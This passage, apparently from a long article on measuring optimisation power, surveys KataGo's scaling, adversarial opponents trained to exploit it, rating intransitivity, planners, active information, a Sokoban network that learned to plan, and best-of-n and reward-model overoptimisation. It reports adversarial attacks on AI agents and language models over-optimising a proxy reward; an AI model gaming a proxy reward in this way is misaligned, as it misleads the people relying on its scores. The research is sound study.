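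Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit of optimisation power, as with random guesses at a hidden number. It isn't known whether Hex networks work like this, and Jones was prepared to call the match a coincidence.

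Training and search could also substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, where rating grows with the logarithm of training computation and also with network size. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimates that, if their formula held for Go, networks up to 100 times larger than AlphaGo Zero's would have reached a higher rating in the same training time. But the paper cautions that Go is a much bigger game with different rules, and a large network runs more slowly, which is a disadvantage in timed play.

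### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

All of this work treats strength as a single quantity that increases with computation. Wang and colleagues then trained an opponent for KataGo whose strength cannot be measured this way.

Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves. The opponent instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. An ordinary Go program's search models the other side as choosing moves the way the program itself would, whereas the opponent's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The opponent could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

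The opponent would have learned little by losing every game, so its training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the opponent was winning more than half its games. Later, the training increased the amount of search that KataGo used.

The first opponent won by what was almost a trick with the rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it would not pass while passing could still change the result, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

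A new opponent, trained the same way against the patched version of KataGo, lures it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this opponent took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Opponent's win rate |
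|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. Even so, search is clearly a poor defence, since 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

The opponent loses to human amateurs, even though the formula would rate it at least 5,100, over 1,200 points above the best human. Its 97% win rate means a lead of more than 600 points over a version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues would place above 4,500.

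People can also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the opponent's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Others have since used the same strategy to beat several more leading programs.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original opponent, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations. But after further training, the opponent could beat KataGo again, winning 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

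Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new opponents against each.

The first was Wu's own, after much more training. A new ring-building opponent still won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations per move. Another opponent exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This opponent, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations.

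For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo defeated nearly all the attacks it had seen. An opponent from outside the arms race, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo, still won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. The same opponent won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence had some effect.

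The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program on a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent at 65,536 simulations. *ResTNet* (2024) mixed the two designs and did better, lowering a ring-building opponent's average success rate from 70%, but Tseng and colleagues note that a mixed network of this kind remained vulnerable.

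KataGo has since moved to transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play for the same amount of search. Given the results of Tseng and colleagues, higher average strength gives little reason to think the rings have stopped working.

These experiments suggest measuring how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. Elo cannot replace this measure. Blocking a known attack takes little computation, but in the arms race finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. An opponent that wins also sets a minimum for the program's exploitability, which is how much worse the program does against its most dangerous opponent than perfect play would.

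### Why one number per player fails

KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats the trained opponent, and the trained opponent beats KataGo. No three ratings can express this. KataGo's would have to be higher than the amateur's, the amateur's higher than the opponent's, and the opponent's higher than KataGo's. In any Elo system, the three gaps add up to zero:

(K − A) + (A − T) + (T − K) = 0

where K, A and T are the ratings of KataGo, the amateur and the trained opponent. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each wins 90% of games against the next. Each result is then worth 3.17 bits of odds, and the three add up to 9.5 bits instead of zero. The best the formula can do is give all three the same rating and predict 50% for every game.

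The ratings also depend on which players enter the tournament. With one amateur, KataGo and the trained opponent, each player's average score is 50%. If a second, identical amateur enters, KataGo's average rises to 63% and the trained opponent's falls to 37%.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2018. One keeps the rating but also gives each player a position (x, y) on a plane. The advantage of player 1 over player 2 becomes

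r₁ − r₂ + (x₁y₂ − y₁x₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the ratings. If the three players have equal ratings and sit at equal distances around a circle, the term in brackets gives each the same advantage over the next. More complicated circles of results need more planes. The formula can then predict who will win, but it no longer ranks the players.

Their other remedy, Nash averaging, starts from a table of results and looks for a mixture of players that no single player can beat on average. Each player's score is its expected result against this mixture. In the example, each of the three players makes up a third of the mixture. A second amateur would share the first one's third, so KataGo's score would stay at 50%. Duplicate entries therefore don't change the scores, but a new kind of player still can. KataGo's weakness stayed hidden for years because nobody had trained a player that exploited it.

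Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles matter less among strong players. They compared real games to a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the variety of strategies that beat each other in circles. It is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end, so the best players should fall into a nearly consistent order. Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against this, because KataGo is very strong and still part of a circle. But the trained opponent is a weak player by every other test. The AlphaGo results suggest that ratings can still work well for comparing two strong programs that both play ordinary Go.

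A measure of optimisation power must count the choice of opponent as part of the problem, because KataGo is far better than an amateur at beating a professional but worse than an amateur at beating the trained opponent.

### Handicaps as a second scale

Go players can use a handicap to measure a wide gap in strength without a chain of intermediate opponents. The weaker side puts extra stones on the board before play starts, and the number of stones that makes the chances of winning equal measures the gap.

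In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to settle much, and Shin would not say that he could beat KataGo consistently with this handicap. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) rates the 2016 AlphaGo three stones weaker than today's KataGo.

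Thinking time affects the handicap as well as ratings. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

A handicap game also tests steering from a bad position. Two stones were worth about 18 points, and the broadcasters' program gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. Against that baseline, KataGo's win in the first game is worth 6.6 bits. But Shin had put his own chances at about 10%. Both figures can be reasonable, because the 99% presumably applies to two players as strong as the program, and Shin expected to make more mistakes than such a player would. Most of the 6.6 bits therefore come from the gap between Shin and a player who could hold the lead.

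KataGo's second move in that game was one that people rarely play. Son recounts in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that this left KataGo fewer variations later. A player with a lead can thus protect it by leaving the opponent fewer decisions that matter.

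Shin also observed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. This fits its search method, which evaluates moves against replies as good as its own and so doesn't favour traps that only a human would fall into. A program that modelled Shin, as the trained opponent modelled KataGo, might have recovered from worse positions.

Circular results are also a problem when strength is measured by handicap. The researcher who learned the ring strategy gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still beat it, though a professional given nine stones would beat practically anyone. If handicaps added up, the researcher would be nine stones stronger than KataGo and about eleven stronger than Shin.

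Chess players give odds by starting without some of their pieces. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) estimated what missing pieces are worth in rating points, using about 3 million positions from human games on Lichess. Pav fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the players' ratings and the pieces each has left.

| Piece | Rating points | Bits of odds |
|---|---|---|
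| Pawn | 68 | 0.6 |
| Knight | 195 | 1.6 |
| Bishop | 214 | 1.8 |
| Rook | 311 | 2.6 |
| Queen | 650 | 5.4 |

By this estimate, a player who is a queen down but rated 650 points higher has an even chance. The figures leave out positions where the next move is a capture, since the other side may be about to win the piece back. If those positions are included, the queen is worth 479 points.

The values also don't apply equally at every level. They come from pieces lost in ordinary games, mostly between players of similar strength, and stronger players make better use of an extra piece. Pav doubts that he could beat Magnus Carlsen even if he started with an extra queen, although an average Lichess player might well win with that advantage against someone of their own level.

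Pav also found that early in the game, a rating lead predicts the winner about as well as the Elo formula implies, but later it predicts less well, probably because some positions are already nearly decided. A stronger player can make up for a lost piece more easily when many moves remain.

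## Planners: the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It has no opponent, so a pool of players can't distort its results as it can in chess and Go.

The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example of a planning problem. The player has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first, and must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Planners usually read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing what each action requires and changes. A general-purpose planner should be able to solve any problem in this language, including ones its programmers never saw.

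### Scores in competitions

The International Planning Competition has compared planners since 1998. The 2023 edition gave each task a score from 0 to 1 in three contests (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*).

In the optimal contest, a planner had 30 minutes to find a plan of the lowest possible cost. It earned one point for succeeding and nothing otherwise. In the satisficing contest it also had 30 minutes but could return any valid plan, for a score of

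C* ÷ C

where C is the cost of its plan and C* the cost of a reference plan. If every move costs the same, a 20-move solution to a puzzle that needs only 15 moves scores 0.75. The agile contest ignored the quality of the plan and rewarded speed. A planner had five minutes, and scored 1 if it finished within a second and otherwise

1 − log T ÷ log 300

where T is the time in seconds. Each doubling of the time costs about 0.12 points, and a planner that takes 17 seconds gets half a point.

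For most tasks, the organisers found an optimal plan themselves and used it as the reference. If the reference were instead the best plan from the competition, a strong new entrant could lower everyone else's score.

Simple and old programs did surprisingly well. Ragnarok, which combines several search methods, won the optimal contest by solving 77 tasks. Blind search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, solved 50, and half of the 22 competitors solved fewer. Many competitors could not properly handle the description of the Rubik's Cube domain, but the same half would have trailed blind search even with that domain excluded. In the other two contests, the organisers ran LAMA, the 2011 winner, for comparison. It scored 68.8 points in the satisficing contest, against 71.9 for the winner (slides by Fišer and Pommerening, 2023, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*).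 In the agile contest, LAMA scored 40.28 and the official winner 40.25.

The totals also depend on which problems the organisers chose. One entry finished near the bottom overall even though it earned 14.1 points in a domain about escaping from a shifting labyrinth, where LAMA earned 1.0 and most others earned nothing. Fišer and Pommerening asked people not to conclude that only the winners are state of the art.

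LAMA's strong showing raised the question of whether planning had progressed at all. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on the same modern hardware, on tasks from 42 domains with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table shows the planners that set a new record.

| Planner | Competition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox | 1998 | 42 |
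| Fast Forward | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA, first version | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, second version | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

All the planners ran on the same hardware, so the rise comes from better programs. Lequen and colleagues counted solved tasks because that was the only measure that programmers in every period had tried to improve. The planner that won the agile contest in 2023 solved only 801, partly because it gives up some coverage for speed. Some old planners are still the best at particular problems. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in one domain where almost no other planner solved more than 20.

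These counts rank planners, but the differences between the counts are hard to interpret. Tasks get harder very quickly as they grow, so solving the last 27 tasks that separate Levitron from Saarplan may have required more improvement than solving a hundred easier ones. LAMA remains a common baseline. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares GPT-5 and two other language models with it on planning tasks.

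### Search economy

Two older textbook measures describe how much of a planner's search was useful. Penetrance is the number of steps in the solution divided by the number of states the program generated while looking for it. A program that generates only the states on the solution path has a penetrance of 1.

The effective branching factor is the number of choices per step that would produce the same amount of search in a perfectly regular tree. If a program generates N states besides the start and finds a solution of d steps, the effective branching factor is the number b for which

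N = b + b² + … + bᵈ

A value of 1 means that the program never left the solution path. The factors for an extra ply of chess search (30 to 40, six, and below two) are essentially the same kind of number.

A program can solve the four-disk Tower of Hanoi by examining every configuration one move from the start, then every configuration two moves away, and so on. The puzzle has 81 configurations and the goal is among the farthest from the start, so in the worst case the program generates all 80 configurations other than the start before it finds the 15-move solution. Its penetrance is then 15 ÷ 80, or 19%, and its effective branching factor is 1.19. With five disks, there are 242 configurations other than the start and the solution has 31 moves. The program searches in exactly the same way, but its penetrance falls to 13%, which suggests that the search is less efficient, and its effective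 branching factor falls to 1.11, which suggests the opposite.

If the program doesn't detect when it returns to an earlier configuration, it generates millions of states for four disks, and the branching factor rises to nearly three.

Both measures describe effort by counting states instead of time, so a program that spends a minute choosing each state can look more efficient than one that finishes the whole puzzle in a second. Neither assesses the plan itself, which has the same 15 moves however the program found it.

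### The Tower of Hanoi in bits

The Tower of Hanoi is small enough to calculate optimisation power exactly, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline. (Researchers have also measured the empowerment of language-model agents in this puzzle.)

The simplest baseline picks a configuration at random. Each of four disks can be on any of three pegs, and their sizes determine their order on a peg, so there are 3⁴ = 81 configurations. Reaching the goal scores log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits.

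A second baseline is a sequence of 15 random legal moves, the length of the shortest solution. There are two legal moves at the start, because only the smallest disk can move, and three at every later configuration on the route. Only one sequence of 15 moves reaches the goal, so the chance of finding it is 1 in 2 × 3¹⁴, or about 1 in 9.6 million, and the solution scores 23.2 bits.

If random moves may go on for ever, they will reach the goal with certainty, and solving the puzzle is worth 0 bits. Alekseyev and Berger (2013), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi with Random Moves*, proved that with n disks this takes on average

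(3ⁿ − 1)(5ⁿ − 3ⁿ) ÷ (2 × 3ⁿ⁻¹)

moves, which is about 806 for four disks and 4,305 for five. A time limit need not be very generous to remove nearly all the bits. With twice the average number of moves, about 1,612 for four disks, a random player succeeds at least half the time, so solving the puzzle within that limit is worth at most 1 bit.

We can also use a more sensible baseline player. If it never takes back the move it has just made, it has two options at every step, and the 15 moves are worth exactly 15 bits. Suppose it also never moves the same disk twice in a row, since one move would have done. Then every second move is forced, and only the smallest disk's eight moves involve a choice between two pegs. The solution is now worth 8 bits, so this one rule accounts for about 15 of the original 23. A player who knows that the smallest disk should keep going round the pegs in the same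 direction only has to choose the direction, which is 1 bit for any number of disks.

| Baseline | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration picked at random | 6.3 bits | 7.9 bits |
| As many random legal moves as the shortest solution has | 23.2 bits | 48.5 bits |
| The same, but never undoing the last move | 15 bits | 31 bits |
| The same, but never moving one disk twice in a row | 8 bits | 16 bits |
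| The smallest disk goes round in one direction, picked at random | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Random legal moves without a limit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the bits grow in proportion to the number of disks, because each extra disk triples the number of configurations and so adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the next three rows, they grow in proportion to the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each disk. With ten disks, the first baseline gives 16 bits and the second about 1,621. A planner credited with a thousand bits may therefore only have solved a long puzzle. A short program that applies the rule for the smallest disk can reach any number of bits, given enough disks.

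The second baseline can also score a plan that is slightly too long. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves eight times. A 16-move solution replaces one of those moves with two, taking the disk through the third peg, so there are eight such solutions. A player making up to 16 random moves has about one chance in 2.6 million of reaching the goal, so this plan scores 21.3 bits. The wasted move lowers the score by 1.9 bits, while the competition's formula would lower its score from 1 to 0.94.

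### Active information

All of these figures assume that the planner reaches the goal. For one that sometimes fails, we can compare its chance of success with that of blind search. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, call the logarithm of this ratio active information:

active information = log₂ (q ÷ p)

where q is the search's probability of success and p the probability for blind search. They illustrate it with a lock that has five wheels numbered from zero to nine. Eight different guesses open it with a probability of 8 in 100,000. If someone reveals that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability rises to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times higher, so the hint is worth 5 bits. If the hint is false, the search does worse than blind guessing and its active information is negative.

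For a planner that always succeeds, active information equals optimisation power, which is 23.2 bits in the Tower of Hanoi with 15 random moves as the baseline. A planner that succeeds half the time has 22.2 bits of active information. The two measures differ most when random moves happen to solve the puzzle. The result then has 23.2 bits of optimisation power, but making random moves has zero active information.

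Active information can also reflect effort rather than power. By Dembski and Marks's calculation, a blind search that makes Q guesses instead of one gains about log₂ Q bits, as long as success remains unlikely. A program that tries all 81 configurations of the four-disk puzzle would gain the full 6.3 bits without any information about where the goal is. The lock example avoids this by giving both searches eight guesses.

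The measure comes from the debate over intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Dembski was one of the movement's most influential writers. He announced the paper under the heading *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009), and *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) lists his affiliation as the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. The 2009 paper builds on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no search method beats another on average over all possible problems. Dembski and Marks conclude that a successful search must contain information about its problem, and that the programmer supplies this information.

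One of their examples was a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves a line from *Hamlet* out of random letters. According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), random typing would need about 10⁴⁰ tries and one version of Dawkins's program about 728. The logarithm of that ratio is about 124 bits. (This compares numbers of tries instead of chances of success. Comparing moves in the same way, the four-disk solution is worth only 5.7 bits, because a random player takes 806 moves on average and the shortest solution 15.)

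Critics accepted most of the mathematics but rejected the conclusion about evolution. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) considered a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbours that differ in one base. Suppose an organism starts with a random sequence and moves once to the fittest neighbour, if that is an improvement. It now reaches the fittest sequence from 3,001 starting points instead of one, which is 11.6 bits of active information. This requires no designer, because it follows from some sequences being fitter than others.

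English also simulated an extreme case in which changing one base makes fitness completely random. An organism that kept climbing until no neighbour was fitter typically ended up fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, which is about 12.3 bits of optimisation power. Real fitness is much less random because physics usually makes similar sequences have similar effects, so climbing is far more successful than in the simulation.

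The critics also object to the baseline and the name. A later theorem by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert states that a search picked at random from all possible searches has at most a 1 in 2 to the power b chance of having at least b bits of active information. But Felsenstein and English point out that "all possible searches" include those that ignore fitness or move away from it, so any process that moves towards higher fitness at all is already exceptional. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a related point, summed up in the title of a notice about his reply, *Häggström: Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007). In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007), Tellgren notes that Dembski and Marks took the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities and renamed it information.

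These criticisms do not affect the arithmetic. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), the critics stated that they had not questioned the theorems, only the conclusions drawn from them. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) explains that a search with b bits of active information does as well as random sampling from a space 2 to the power b times smaller. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) develops ways to estimate active information from repeated runs, which is necessary when nobody can calculate a system's chance of success.

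Blind search is only one possible baseline, as Dembski and Marks acknowledged. A planner's bits of optimisation power come from its description of the puzzle, its programmers' knowledge of search, and the computation it runs.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

The planners in the competition use search methods that people designed. A neural network can also learn something like planning from rewards alone.

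In Sokoban, the player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes. The networks had no built-in search procedure, but they were recurrent, so the results of earlier calculations remained available at later steps.

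After training, Guez and colleagues made the networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave them more time to compute without changing the position. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network showed no such improvement.

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the experiment with 50,000 medium levels. Their network solved 76.6% of them when it started moving at once and 81.3% after six extra steps. More than six brought no further gain. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also found that performance improved with up to five extra steps, on both medium and hard levels.

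In active information, the gain from 76.6% to 81.3% is log₂ (81.3 ÷ 76.6), or 0.09 bits. The probability that random moves would solve a level cancels out, so it isn't needed. The gain is small partly because even a network that solved every level would have added only 0.38 bits. Odds of success, which chess ratings use, have no such upper limit. Measured by odds, the extra steps add 0.41 bits, which would be about 49 rating points.

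The extra steps helped on some levels and hurt on others. The network solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. Among levels it solved both times, its solution became shorter in 19% of all cases and longer in 5%.

The network's behaviour suggests why waiting helps. On the levels it solved only after waiting, it took longer to place the first three boxes and less time to place the last. In one level, without waiting, it pushed one box one square to the right and went back for another, but by then a third could no longer reach its target. After waiting, it started with a different box and solved the level. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues think the network sometimes acts on a plan for only some of the boxes, which can be reasonable because training penalised every step.

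The network also sometimes walks in circles without touching a box. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps removes about 75% of them. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made the network stand still for as many steps as a circle had taken, it then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They could also read much of the network's plan from its internal activity. The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and improved faster during the circle than at other times. These results are good evidence that the network walks in circles to gain time for planning. The researchers study the network partly because an AI system that learns to plan may pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

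Levels whose shortest solutions were longer tended to need more waiting time. But the waiting time was only weakly related to the number of states that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the network and A* use different rules of thumb, so a level that leads one into many dead ends may be easy for the other. So one planner's search effort is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a different kind of planner.

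The network can also be faster than explicit search. Guez and colleagues trained a larger version on medium levels, and it solved 80% of a set of hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours.

Adding computation within each step also helps only up to a point. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared recurrent networks with the same small computing budget but different numbers of layers. After 50 million training steps, networks with one layer solved 86% of ordinary levels, those with four solved 93%, and those with 16 solved 79%. Extra steps don't make up for every weakness either. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many extra steps it had.

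## Language models trained on a reward: distance from the starting model

A planner's score in bits depends on a baseline that someone has to choose, such as random legal moves. For a language model trained on a reward, the natural baseline is the model before that training. The starting model already writes fluent English, so the trained model's score leaves out fluency and counts only what the reward changed.

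The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers can use its scores for reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats the KL divergence from the starting model as the amount of optimisation either method has done.

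Researchers estimate this divergence by sampling many answers from the trained model. For each answer, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm, then they average the results. An answer that training made 22,000 times as likely contributes about 10 nats. The divergence adds up over an answer's tokens (words and word fragments), so 10 nats over a 200-token answer averages only 0.05 nats per token.

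### Best-of-16 in bits

Best-of-n is simple enough to calculate by hand, and for n = 16 there are three reasonable answers.

The quickest is to say that the best of sixteen answers is a one-in-sixteen result, which is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

The second is the expected optimisation power, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines it, with the starting model as the baseline and the reward model's ranking as the preference ordering. With so many possible answers, one random draw scores 1 nat on average. Its score has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts a year on average and never wears out, but may fail at any moment. Best-of-16 keeps the highest of sixteen such scores, like waiting for the last of sixteen bulbs to fail. The first failure takes a sixteenth of a year on average, the next another fifteenth, and the last bulb burns alone for a full year. The total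 is the harmonic number

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats = 4.9 bits

The third is the KL divergence. If an answer ranks above a fraction u of the starting model's answers, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n selects gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n = 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats = 2.6 bits

The 4-bit figure describes a method that always picks an answer from the top sixteenth. Best-of-16 does so only 64% of the time, so it moves the distribution by less than 4 bits. Expected optimisation power is higher because it gives extra credit for results near the top and gives even a single random draw 1.44 bits. Best-of-16 scores 3.4 bits more than a single random draw.

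| Answers drawn | log₂ n | Expected optimisation power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.4 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2.2 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 4.9 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 10.8 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 16.7 bits | 14.4 bits |

For large n, all three grow by one bit with each doubling, so the choice between them matters most when n is small.

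The threshold method, which keeps drawing answers until one lands in the top sixteenth, does have a divergence of exactly 4 bits. It takes 16 draws on average, the same number as best-of-16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. By its formulas, the threshold method's answer beats a random answer from the starting model 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, so it wins more often for the same average number of draws. But best-of-n wins more often for the same divergence, since best-of-31 also reaches 96.9% with a divergence of only 3.6 bits.

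The threshold method needs a cut-off score, and the share of answers that would pass it is usually unknown. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence can still be estimated by counting draws until an answer passes. If the first passing answer comes on draw M, the (M − 1)th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), estimates the divergence in nats and is correct on average.

### When the best-of-n formula is wrong

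Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n. Researchers had used it for years as the exact value, which assumes that no two answers tie and that the model practically never gives the same answer twice.

If a model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half, best-of-16 gives the good one almost every time. The true divergence is then just under its maximum of 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.6 bits and keeps growing with n. Expected optimisation power is also about 1 bit if ties are counted correctly. Only log₂ n still gives 4 bits, because it measures effort, in number of draws, regardless of what they produced.

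Real prompts can behave like this example. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where one answer is very likely, and found that the formula gave a value well above the true one even at around 20 draws. The formula is much more reliable when answers are long and varied. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With 16 draws and no answer more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is less than 0.005 nats.

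The starting model's probability of giving the best answer limits the divergence of best-of-n, however many answers are sampled. If that probability is 1 in 100, the divergence can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Beirami and colleagues therefore proposed an estimator that uses the starting model's probability of the chosen answer, and it followed the true divergence closely in their tests. Earlier comparisons overestimated the divergence of best-of-n, so the correction favours it.

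### How far a model can move before it gets worse

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to carefully measure this effect as a function of KL divergence, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series.

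Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from humans, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold score. They used this model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

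The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

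Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the results well. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to results they had already seen.

The clean curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy gave its highest score among 10 answers to "A sponge". Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado and had a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The gold model is also a neural network, and the study could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies.

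Ordinary random errors in the proxy would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. Optimisation then selects equally for quality and lucky noise, so half of every gain in the proxy's score is real, and the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. So either the noise follows some other distribution or the proxy also fails in another way. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, the proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

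Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They concluded that a larger model does not apply more optimisation power to the reward model.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

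Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, and its gold score rose and fell more slowly as divergence grew. Divergence therefore makes the reinforcement-learning runs look much more heavily optimised than they were. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence works well for tracking one method but should not be used to compare different ones.

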